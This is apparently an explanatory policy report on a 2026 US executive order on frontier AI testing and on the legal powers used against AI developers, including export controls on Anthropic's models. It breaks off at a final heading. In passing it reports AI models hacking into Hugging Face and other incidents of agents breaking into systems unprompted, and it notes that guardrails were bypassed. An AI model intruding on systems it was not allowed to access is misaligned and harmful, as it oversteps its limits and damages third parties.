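The order's benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests for comparing models, measure only "advanced cyber capabilities," meaning what a model can do in hacking and related work. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model under the order.

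The tests and the threshold are secret. The secrecy is easy to justify, since an adversary could learn a good deal about American defenses from a list of tasks that worry the NSA, and a developer that knew the tests could train its model to fail them. But it also prevents a company from determining on its own whether its model is covered. The three departments are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate."

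The NSA director makes the covered-model determination after consulting the four parties in the table, which do not include the Treasury or Commerce. The Treasury helps build the benchmarks but has no guaranteed say in the determination, which significantly limits the influence that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gained from the order. The order's phrase "such a determination" could mean deciding where the threshold lies, whether a particular model has crossed it, or both.

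The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a policy proposal by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, interprets the order as having the NSA both write the standard and judge models against it. Liu argues that the NSA should not do both, because nobody outside the agency has the expertise and access to catch its mistakes. She recommends that federally funded research centers check the assessments before cleared officials make the final decision. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers.

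The proposal would make the NSA's judgments more reliable, but the centers would be more independent of the industry than of the government. Liu's candidates include the Carnegie Mellon institute that works on Gold Eagle, and she wants the Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, to designate the assessors. An extra check would also take time, and the access period lasts at most 30 days.

The Congressional Research Service criticized the NSA's role less than it criticized the order's omissions. The order does not define a covered frontier model or make clear who should do the technical work on the benchmarks and with what resources. The service warned that reviewers could miss dangerous models if major developers do not take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. The division of labor is also easy to misread. The service's own summary lists the NSA first for the benchmarks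 and the Treasury first for the framework, although the order gives both tasks jointly to the same three departments.

### From a finished model to its first customers

Suppose a company finishes a model that can find flaws in banking software and write programs to exploit them. It wants to give the model to a few banks and a power company on March 31 and to sell it to everyone in June.

The company first decides whether to involve the government. Section 3 cannot serve as the basis for a licensing requirement, so the company doesn't violate the order by staying out. If it takes part, it can ask during development whether the model meets the designation. The order doesn't specify where to send this request, and in September people in the industry told Axios that they still didn't know how to start the process.

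Officials then run the classified benchmarks on the model. After consulting the others, the NSA director decides that it is a covered frontier model. The company can argue its case informally, but the order does not provide for an appeal.

The next step is government access, which the framework provides for up to 30 days before the company plans to release the model to "other trusted partners." The banks and the power company get it on March 31, so officials could have it from March 1 at the earliest, but they and the company could agree on a shorter period, such as two weeks. During this time the government must follow rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and protection of the company's intellectual property.

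If the 30 days ran before public release instead, as many press accounts say, officials would first see the model in May, after the banks had been using it for weeks. The two readings are equivalent only if a company releases a model to everyone at once, with no earlier partners. The order doesn't explain how to count the 30 days in that case.

The company and the government choose the trusted partners together. The order does not name the official who speaks for the government, provide a way to settle disagreements or list any qualifications for partners. A community bank that wants early access, for example, can't look up whether it is eligible. Liu suggests that NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria based on what a partner does. This would give Commerce a more definite role than it has now.

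If officials conclude that the model is too dangerous to release in June, they can ask the company to wait or to add safeguards, but they cannot use section 3 to block the release. The company decides when to release the model, unless an official uses a power under another law, as the Commerce Department did with export controls on June 12.

### The security memorandum of June 5

The June order mainly covers models that companies plan to release and the systems those models could attack. NSPM-11, the memorandum Trump signed three days later, mainly covers AI that the military and intelligence agencies use. It replaced NSM-25, a Biden memorandum on the same subject.

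Trump told the agencies to quickly adopt the best models from several suppliers, build secure computing facilities and set up a reserve of outside AI experts, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. The defense secretary must update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The agencies must ensure that no company can, without approval, disable or alter a system that American forces depend on.

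Some of the memorandum's tasks support the June order. After consulting the science adviser, the secretaries of defense and energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA director are to work with industry to protect data centers and advanced AI. This could include joint testing and sharing threat information, according to the Congressional Research Service. The memorandum therefore gives the director of national intelligence and the energy secretary work that the order does not.

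The memorandum also gives the government more leverage over developers. Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz explain in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that an agency must end its contracts with an AI company that repeatedly limits how the government may use its technology. Nguyen was formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, and Horowitz worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon. They connect the rule to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let its model be used in lethal autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. In May the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, so several large developers had contracts to lose.

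Nguyen points out that Biden's administration sent frontier models to NIST for voluntary testing, while the memorandum has the security agencies build their own means of testing and make reliability a condition of the contract. He thinks this can work, but that the memorandum doesn't settle whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what counts as a lawful use. Horowitz sees more continuity with Biden's policy than the White House admits, particularly in keeping commanders responsible for the AI they use. He mainly doubts whether this administration will follow its own rules.

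### The unpublished framework

The voluntary framework was due on Saturday, August 1. The following Monday, a White House official said it "was complete by the deadline," according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A government list of withheld records supports this. It includes a seven-page file called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models," dated July 31, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a report on an AI news site. The official's statement did not cover the classified benchmarks, which were due the same day.

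OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On August 4, White House staff went through the final version with a larger group of companies, including Nvidia, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies expected to follow it have had to rely largely on memory.

The public knows about the framework's contents only through anonymous people who were briefed on these meetings. According to their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. People can use a closed model only through the developer's own service, while anyone can download and run an open model. The framework does not define "state of the art" or "national security risk." One person told Axios in September that the definition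 amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean."

This definition differs from the one in the order, which bases coverage on hacking ability and doesn't exempt open models. It may be broader for closed models, since hacking is only one kind of national security risk. For open models it leaves a large gap, because an attacker can download one and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. The framework could not have done much about Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, because their developers have little reason to seek Washington's approval, as a lobbyist told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). But the exemption also applies to American companies, which the government could have asked to share an open model before releasing it.

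The same sources said the framework limits which employees can use a model during the review and requires secure storage and detailed logs of who has access. These rules address developers' reasonable fear that an unreleased model could be stolen, since a copy could be worth billions of dollars to a competitor. Officials from several offices take part in each review.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which makes the results more likely to apply to the product customers receive but leaves companies less time to fix whatever the reviewers find. Problems can also arise long before that stage. In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and Anthropic later confirmed three incidents of its own, according to Fortune (2026). The order did not ask for a process for publicly reporting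 incidents that models cause before their release, and the framework has none, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September.

People in the industry told Semafor that the secrecy might also deter companies that officials had not briefed, because those companies knew too little about the process. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime." His objection applies more to the way officials handled particular models in June than to the framework itself, which by every account remains voluntary.

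### Who has reviewed which models

The government was reviewing models and influencing their release well before the framework existed. By late June, OpenAI, Google and others were submitting models, and the White House was pressing Meta to join them, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026).

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the best-documented case. The White House got an early look at the model's capabilities, and the administration then asked OpenAI to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on June 24. Altman told employees that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview, according to a memo that The Information obtained and Tech Brew quoted. He said this was not the company's "preferred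 long term model."

Under the order, the developer and the government choose partners together. In Altman's account, the government could veto any customer, even though OpenAI had formally agreed only to a voluntary process. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, after saying it had received a green light from the government, according to Fortune (2026). Altman said OpenAI had made changes during the talks but did not describe them. The public release came only about two weeks after the request, but OpenAI had reason to think it needed permission.

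The first review that a developer publicly confirmed after the August deadline was of OpenAI's Astra, the first model that OpenAI had rated "critical" for hacking ability on its own scale. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman called the review a "productive process" and noted that it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it."

By early October the government had used the process for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to anonymous sources cited in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). The article describes the reviews as "managed within the Commerce Department." This is surprising, since Trump had given Commerce only a consulting role, but it doesn't contradict the order. The order specifies who designs the process and who determines which models are covered, but not which officials will do the testing. It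 refers only to developers giving access to "the Federal Government."

Commerce was also the practical choice because CAISI was already testing models by agreement with the main developers, while the Treasury had no comparable team and CISA was short-staffed. "Managed" might mean only that Commerce schedules the work and deals with the companies while NSA specialists run the hacking tests, which would fit the earlier report that several offices take part. The sources did not explain how the agencies split the work, or whether the NSA director had formally designated any of these models as covered.

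The public knows little about the results, partly because, according to Gizmodo, officials told CAISI to pause its reports while agencies carried out the order. CAISI may therefore have gained work from the order but lost the ability to publish its findings.

### The lawsuit over the framework

On August 7 Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that often sues the administration, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. On September 1 it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the science office, the Treasury and Commerce's export-control bureau, according to its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026). Two weeks later it narrowed its request to the framework, the identities of the trusted partners, the terms for joining Gold Eagle and the legal authority for both programs.

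The government reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September about producing documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On October 30, it answered that it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would release none, even in part, Bot Mutiny reported.

The government cited three exemptions for the framework. The first covers classified information, the second covers information that another statute protects, and the third mainly covers drafts, internal advice and legal consultations. The third is an odd choice because the White House had called the framework complete.

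The claim that the framework is classified is also hard to reconcile with what happened in August. The order classifies the benchmarks but not the framework, and officials had shown the framework to a room of company staff. A White House official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily share a document widely just because it was unclassified. Officials may have classified the document afterward, or classified only some passages. If only some passages are classified, the government would normally have to release the rest unless another exemption covers it.

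## What can an executive order do under existing AI and cybersecurity law?

The unpublished framework cannot give the government a power over AI developers that neither Congress nor the Constitution has granted. An executive order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's constitutional powers or on powers that Congress has delegated, as Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a Congressional Research Service guide.

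A president who wants to demand something from a private company usually needs a statute that allows the demand. An executive order also can't create its own funding, because under the Constitution the government can spend only what Congress has appropriated. Nor can an order override a statute. In 1995 President Clinton told agencies to stop contracting with companies that permanently replaced striking workers. A federal appeals court rejected the order the next year because federal labor law allows employers to hire such replacements.

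Congress can pass a law to override an order that rests on delegated power, but not one that rests on powers the Constitution gives only to the president. It can also try to withhold money from programs that an order creates, according to the National Constitution Center's *Defining the President's Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders*.

People who object to an order usually challenge the agency that carries it out. The Administrative Procedure Act, the main law on how agencies make decisions, does not let courts review the president's actions directly. But Richards notes that a court can set aside an agency's action under an order if that action conflicts with a statute.

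### The steel seizure case

The leading case on these limits is the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

The United States was fighting in Korea, and the steelworkers' union had called a national strike for April 9. A few hours before it was due to begin, President Truman ordered the Commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. He said a stoppage would endanger American troops. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three.

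Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, found no source for Truman's power in the acts of Congress or the Constitution. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected letting the government seize plants during labor disputes. Two statutes did allow some seizures, but the government admitted it had not met their conditions. One was the Defense Production Act, whose procedure the government called "much too cumbersome" for the crisis.

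Truman's order invoked the "Constitution and laws of the United States" and his role as commander in chief, but named no statute. The Federal Register text of Trump's June 2026 order opens with a similar general phrase. Presidents use this wording routinely, but whether an order is lawful depends on the legal authority for each instruction in it.

Courts now rely less on Black's opinion than on a separate one by Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result. He sorted presidential actions by their relation to what Congress has done:

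- **Congress has authorized the action.** The president's authority is "at its maximum," because it combines the president's own powers with everything Congress can delegate.
- **Congress has neither authorized nor prohibited it.** The president has to rely on independent powers, in a "zone of twilight" where Congress may share the authority. Jackson thought that events would matter more than legal theory in such cases.
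- **The action conflicts with what Congress wants.** The president's power is "at its lowest ebb." The president can win only if the Constitution puts the subject beyond Congress's control.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest group because Congress had already passed laws on when the government could take over a plant, and Truman had not followed them.

### Voluntary and compulsory review

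A review that developers agree to is easy to defend legally. The president can tell officials to test models, and Congress has told the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, to work with industry on AI, so much of the June framework has support in statute. Other parts, such as the NSA director's decision about which models are covered, mostly concern how the president organizes the executive branch. A developer that freely offered access would also struggle to show in court that the government harmed it by accepting.

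Companies may be less free to refuse in practice. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, an analysis by the law firm Skadden, that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources or become trusted partners. The order contains no penalty for refusing, so a company that felt pressured would have to challenge the contract decision or other action that hurt it.

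If Trump instead relied on no statute and ordered every developer to submit new models for government approval before release, the order would fail under Black's opinion, because making rules for private businesses is Congress's job.

Jackson's approach leaves more to argue about. Government lawyers could point out that Congress has passed no law on releasing frontier models, which would put the order in the zone of twilight. Opponents could reply that Congress chose voluntary cooperation in the AI and cybersecurity laws it passed, so a compulsory review would go against its wishes. This reply is weaker than the steel companies' argument, because Congress had specifically rejected the power Truman claimed.

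Even in the zone of twilight, Trump would need some constitutional power of his own. Jackson was willing to read the commander in chief's powers broadly when they were used against the outside world, but not when Truman used them in a domestic labor dispute. A court might be more sympathetic if a foreign government were about to use a particular model in an attack. Three justices would have upheld Truman's seizure because of the emergency. A permanent approval system for all new models would be much harder to justify as a response to an emergency.

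If Trump relied on a statute, the order could move into Jackson's strongest group, but only if the statute covered what he was doing. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, the Supreme Court has also required clear authorization from Congress for agency decisions of great economic and political importance. A court could decide that controlling the release of frontier models is one of those decisions.

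### The laws behind each part of the order

The only laws Executive Order 14409 cites by number are a definition of national security systems and three criminal statutes. The table matches each part of the order with the main laws that appear to support it.

| Part of the order | Main legal basis | Who has to obey |
|---|---|---|
| National security systems, 2(a) | 44 U.S.C. 3552, 3553 and 3557; National Security Directive 42 | Agencies that operate those systems |
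| Pentagon systems, 2(b) | 10 U.S.C. 113; 44 U.S.C. 3553(e) | The Pentagon |
| Directives on civilian systems, 2(c) | 44 U.S.C. 3552 to 3554 | Civilian agencies |
| Help for states, hospitals, banks and utilities, 2(c) | 6 U.S.C. 652 and 659 | Nobody outside the government; they can refuse the help |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws, 2(d) | 6 U.S.C. 665d and 1501 to 1510 | Agencies; companies that share information must follow privacy rules |
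| Grants and hiring, 2(e) and 2(f) | Existing appropriations; civil service law in title 5 | Agencies |
| Model testing and the voluntary framework, 3 | 15 U.S.C. 272 and 278h-1; the president's power to direct agencies | Agencies |
| Prosecution of AI-assisted hacking, 4 | 18 U.S.C. 1028, 1030 and 1343 | Everyone |

As the right-hand column shows, little of the order applies to private companies. If a company chooses not to work with the government, only the criminal laws apply to it, and they already applied before Trump signed the order.

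### Who secures the government's own computers

The order's instructions on federal networks have the firmest legal basis. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, the OMB director oversees security policy for agencies' civilian systems, and the homeland security secretary oversees how agencies carry it out.

The secretary of homeland security can issue a binding operational directive, which the U.S. Code defines as "a compulsory direction to an agency" to protect federal information and systems. Agency heads must comply. The secretary can also issue an emergency directive in response to a serious threat, and it can cover systems that contractors run for agencies. CISA handles these directives for the department.

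Trump told Homeland Security to use binding operational directives "and other guidance" to spread AI-enabled defenses, but the directives apply only to federal agencies, not to hospitals or banks. CISA can offer a rural hospital a tool for finding software flaws, but it can't use a directive to make the hospital install it.

Congress also limited the directives that Homeland Security can issue to agencies. The OMB director can revise or repeal any that depart from OMB's policies. The directives must not conflict with the security standards that the Commerce secretary issues for federal systems, and the homeland security secretary cannot tell Commerce what to put in those standards. Commerce therefore has a stronger position in civilian cybersecurity than its consulting role in the June order suggests.

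Homeland Security's directives do not apply to national security systems. The head of each agency that operates such a system is responsible for protecting it. These systems include those that agencies use for intelligence, military command or weapons, and those that are always protected because they hold classified information. An ordinary payroll system does not qualify just because it supports a military or intelligence mission.

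The NSA's central role comes from National Security Directive 42, which President George H. W. Bush signed in July 1990. It made the NSA director the "National Manager" for the security of these systems. In 2022 Congress recognized the position in a law on the intelligence agencies' systems. The National Manager must review the minimum security requirements at least every two years, and the head of an intelligence agency can exempt a system only under procedures the National Manager sets.

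None of this gives the NSA power over a private developer's unreleased model. Under the June order, the NSA director decides which models are covered frontier models "for the purposes of this order." That decision determines which models the voluntary framework applies to, but it creates no duty for the developer.

The 2014 act also gives the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence OMB's policy powers over the most sensitive systems of the military and the intelligence agencies. The intelligence director therefore had some statutory authority over cybersecurity before taking over the White House's AI task force, but that authority covered the government's own computers.

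### CISA, the national cyber director and the Treasury

The 2018 act that created CISA mostly has it coordinate and assist. Congress has given it a few powers over companies, such as the power to subpoena an internet provider to find out who owns a vulnerable system that is part of critical infrastructure. A 2022 law also requires certain infrastructure operators to report cyberattacks and ransom payments to the government. Neither the subpoena power nor the reporting requirement lets CISA inspect an AI model.

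The statute that created the national cyber director, 6 U.S.C. 1500, gives the director no power over private companies. When Sean Cairncross's office negotiated with AI developers in the spring of 2026, it could offer them influence over the order's wording but had no authority to make them accept the result.

The Treasury's legal basis for running a clearinghouse is strongest where banks are involved. Under 6 U.S.C. 665d, the department responsible for each infrastructure sector must support the companies in it, and the Treasury has this role for finance. The statute applies less clearly to flaws in hospital or power-grid software. This is unlikely to make the clearinghouse illegal, because participation is voluntary and CISA, which has a much broader mandate, helps run it. But outside finance, the Treasury depends on other agencies' authority as well as their expertise.

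### NIST and the National AI Initiative Act

Congress has given NIST broad authority to do research, develop measurements and work with companies. The Commerce secretary can make NIST's security standards mandatory for federal systems, but they are generally voluntary for private companies unless a contract or another law requires them.

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 (15 U.S.C. 9401 and following) mainly coordinates federal AI research. It also required NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which NIST published in January 2023. The act does not require testing before a model is released, and it gives no agency the power to block a release.

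NIST's earlier testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic fit this approach. According to the Congressional Research Service, they gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, but did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier developer. A developer that stops cooperating with CAISI, NIST's testing center, does not violate any statute.

### Is the information-sharing law in force?

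When a company tells the government about a flaw in its software, a customer could use the report in a lawsuit, or a regulator could treat it as evidence of carelessness. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 ("the 2015 act" here, to avoid confusion with the agency CISA) reduces such risks.

Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, companies may share cyber threat information with each other and with the government, but must remove personal information. In return, they get some protection from lawsuits, antitrust claims and public disclosure (Congressional Research Service, *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, 2026). Governments may not use the shared information to regulate a company's lawful activities, though the U.S. Code makes an exception for some cybersecurity rules.

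The 2015 act does not let federal agencies require companies to provide information. It also doesn't let them make a contract or grant conditional on a company sharing threat information, according to the U.S. Code's *Domestic Security* title. But section 1507(d) of the U.S. Code preserves any duty to report under another law. The licensing disclaimer in the June order similarly rules out one source of authority without affecting the others.

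The June order does not settle whether companies can safely send reports to the clearinghouse. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) notes that the order does not address whether the public could obtain the reports or whether the government could use them in enforcement actions. The 2015 act partly answers this question, because its protections can cover information about a software vulnerability even if an AI system found it.

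However, a company generally has to send electronic reports to the government through a Homeland Security process to be protected from lawsuits, so a company that reports directly to the Treasury may not be covered. An unreleased AI model also isn't a report about a threat, so a developer that hands one over for testing has to rely mainly on its agreement with the government and on trade secret law.

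As of early December 2026, the 2015 act was due to expire on December 11, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Its original ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025, during a government shutdown, and Congress revived it on November 12. It lapsed again for several days after January 30, 2026. In *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned that the short renewals made it hard for companies to know whether they could rely on the act. Congress later extended it past September 2026 with another stopgap.

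Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew the cyber information-sharing law through 2035, and the Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multiyear renewal. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has insisted that any long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). A spending bill that the House introduced on December 8 would briefly extend the act again, according to Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026).

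The Treasury could keep running the clearinghouse if the act lapsed, since sharing information about flaws would not automatically become illegal. But companies would lose the act's protections for new reports, and their lawyers might tell them to stop reporting flaws. Trump cannot restore those protections by executive order, because they limit lawsuits and disclosure laws that Congress and the states created.

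### Computer crime

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 18 U.S.C. 1030, applies to everyone, including AI companies. The act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it, or to deliberately damage one with malicious code. Some victims can also sue.

The act punishes breaking into computers but does not prohibit building or releasing a model that could help someone do it. The June order affects only which cases prosecutors pursue. The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) that the order's instruction on AI-assisted hacking may signal a heightened focus on such cases.

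The act is hardest to apply when an AI agent breaks into a computer without anyone telling it to. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In a case like this, a prosecutor would have to show that a person or the company had the required intent, and an executive order cannot lower that standard. Latham & Watkins advises companies to limit what their agents can access and to keep detailed logs, which would also help establish what the company knew.

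### Biden's reporting rule

President Biden's 2023 order on AI, Executive Order 14110, imposed stronger requirements on developers than Trump's did. Under it, the Commerce Department had to require companies that were training, or planned to train, the most powerful models to report their training plans, how they protected the models from theft, and the results of safety tests. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the requirement applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data. California, New York and Illinois later used the 10²⁶ figure to define frontier models in their laws, according to Latham & Watkins.

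Biden relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. 4555), which lets the president demand information from any person to carry out the act, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. A person who willfully refuses can face a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. In January 2024 the White House said it had used the act to make developers report safety test results. That September, BIS, the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

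Republican critics and free-market groups objected that Congress had passed the Defense Production Act to help the government get supplies in an emergency, and that Biden was using it to supervise a new industry without asking Congress. But Commerce had long used section 705 to survey defense suppliers, and the section covers more than shortages. Since the military uses AI, studying the industry's ability to support defense was a reasonable use of the section.

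The critics had a stronger argument against the permanent rule. A one-time survey of the industry looks much like the studies that section 705 describes, but regular reports on every large model, including its safety tests, look more like ongoing regulation. A court might have wanted clearer permission from Congress for requiring them. No court settled the question before Trump revoked the order.

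Biden's rule required companies to report but not to wait for approval, so it was compulsory but not a licensing system. Trump's revocation removed Biden's instruction to Commerce but could not repeal section 705, which a president can use again as long as Congress keeps it in force.

### The licensing disclaimer

Under section 3(c) of Trump's order, nothing "in this section shall be construed to authorize" mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The disclaimer therefore applies to section 3, which covers the framework and the classified tests. Levi and colleagues wrote that it applied to the whole order, which is broader than the wording supports, while Morrison Foerster applied it to the framework.

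The difference has little effect on the rest of the order, since no other section claims to create a licensing system. It matters more that the disclaimer doesn't cover powers outside the order. Even if Trump had written "nothing in this order," the disclaimer would only have kept agencies from using the order as their legal basis for requiring a license, not from requiring one under another law.

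The disclaimer also covers only license, preclearance and permit requirements for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. A rule like Biden's, which required companies to report test results but let them release their models whenever they liked, would probably fall outside it. So might a contract that required a supplier to let the government test its models. A test that a developer had to complete before release would be closer to preclearance, even if officials called it something else.

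The disclaimer does have some effect. If the Treasury or the NSA tried to make the framework a condition for releasing models, a developer could cite section 3(c) as proof that Trump had not authorized this. Courts start with the text when interpreting an order, according to Richards. The agency would then need authority from a statute, and neither has one that plainly covers model releases.

### The general provisions

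Section 5 repeats the standard closing clauses of Trump's January 2025 order on AI. One clause preserves the powers Congress has already given agencies but adds none. For example, the Commerce Department keeps its power over exports, but NIST still has no power to stop a release.

The clause requiring agencies to act within existing law does not make an unlawful instruction lawful. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled against Trump's first-term order to withhold federal grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration officials, even though that order contained similar language.

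Section 5(c) rules out lawsuits based on the order itself, so a developer could not sue simply because officials had kept its model for 45 days instead of 30. It would have to base its claim on a contract, a statute or a constitutional right. The licensing disclaimer is also unenforceable on its own.

If the Commerce Department required a license before a developer could let foreign customers use a new model, the developer might object that Trump had promised not to license AI models. Commerce could answer that it was using an export-control statute and did not need section 3 for authority. It could add that section 5 preserves its existing powers and gives the developer no right to enforce the disclaimer.

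The developer could still argue that the export statute did not cover the model, or that Commerce had acted without a good reason. A court would decide the case mainly on the statute and the facts, and might give the order little weight. Commerce could act without Trump revoking or amending anything. On June 12, ten days after he signed the order, the department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models.

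## Which laws has the government used to compel AI companies?

In 2026 the Commerce Department and the Pentagon each used its own legal powers against Anthropic, and neither needed the June order. That June, OpenAI limited a release at the government's request but did not cite any legal order.

| Law | Who used it | What it required | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Commerce secretary, June 12 | A license before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Commerce withdrew the requirement on June 30 |
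| 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Defense secretary, March 3 | Exclusion of Anthropic from contracts for national security systems | A district court ruled the exclusion unlawful on August 27 |
| 41 U.S.C. 4713 (Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018) | Defense secretary, March 3 | Exclusion of Anthropic's Claude models from the Pentagon's supply chain | An appeals court upheld the exclusion on September 25; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |
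| Defense Production Act | Defense secretary, as a threat on February 24 | Supply of Claude to the military without usage restrictions | The threat was not carried out |

### How an export license requirement works

The Export Control Reform Act covers software and technology as well as physical goods. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that issues export licenses, usually imposes license requirements by publishing a rule. It can also privately tell a single company that it needs a license for particular transactions, in what lawyers call an "is-informed" letter. The requirement takes effect immediately, and BIS doesn't have to publish a draft or collect comments first.

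Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. They often come before a broader public rule.

An export can also happen entirely inside the United States. If an engineer in California shows controlled technical plans to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the regulations treat this as a "deemed export" to China, because the colleague could take the knowledge home. The rule doesn't apply to colleagues who are lawful permanent residents.

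For AI, the rule applies most clearly to model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy, so an Anthropic employee from abroad who works directly with them could be receiving an export. But ordinary customers never receive the weights, because they only send prompts to Anthropic's servers and get answers back.

### The June 12 letter

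Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, with guardrails meant to keep users from the model's most dangerous hacking abilities. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, reportedly told the government that researchers had found a way around the guardrails. Unnamed sources told Axios that Amazon dealt with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but they did not say what part, if any, he played in the decision that followed.

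*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the administration's side as told by David Sacks, by then an outside adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government demonstrated the problem, and that the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. When Anthropic refused, he said, the government reluctantly turned to export controls. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow weakness that exposed a handful of minor software flaws. It said the government already knew about these flaws and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them. Outsiders would need the test results to judge who was right.

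Anthropic received the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report. He cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

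The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic withdrew them from everyone within hours because it could not sort its users by nationality at short notice. A developer that could check nationality could obey a similar letter and keep serving Americans, so Commerce's power to shut down a model in the United States depends partly on how the company identifies its customers.

Lutnick acted much faster than the officials who had negotiated the June order. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that the export controls had not gone through an interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Ten days earlier, Trump had given Commerce only a consulting role in testing frontier models. Under its own statute, Commerce could do more to a developer than any of the three departments that were supposed to design the testing.

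### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's senior technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington on Monday, June 15. Chris Fall, the director of Commerce's testing center, CAISI, held technical meetings there. Meanwhile, Lutnick attended the G7 summit in France and discussed wider access to advanced models with other governments. Axios' sources said Lutnick had been out of favor at the White House for straying from the administration's message in interviews, but a senior official praised him for "fixing a problem."

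On June 26 Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions. Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees without a license, and its own foreign employees could use the model again. Anthropic said these were American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the letter said Anthropic had "committed to work with the U.S. government on protocols and standards and releases," but did not explain what this involved.

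Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models in a June 30 letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He said BIS had evaluated the diversion risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 on July 1, nineteen days after the shutdown, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

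Anthropic no longer needed a license after that. It is less clear whether its June 26 commitment still applied. If "releases" meant future models, Anthropic had promised under pressure much of what the June order asked developers to do voluntarily. Commerce can send another letter at any time.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

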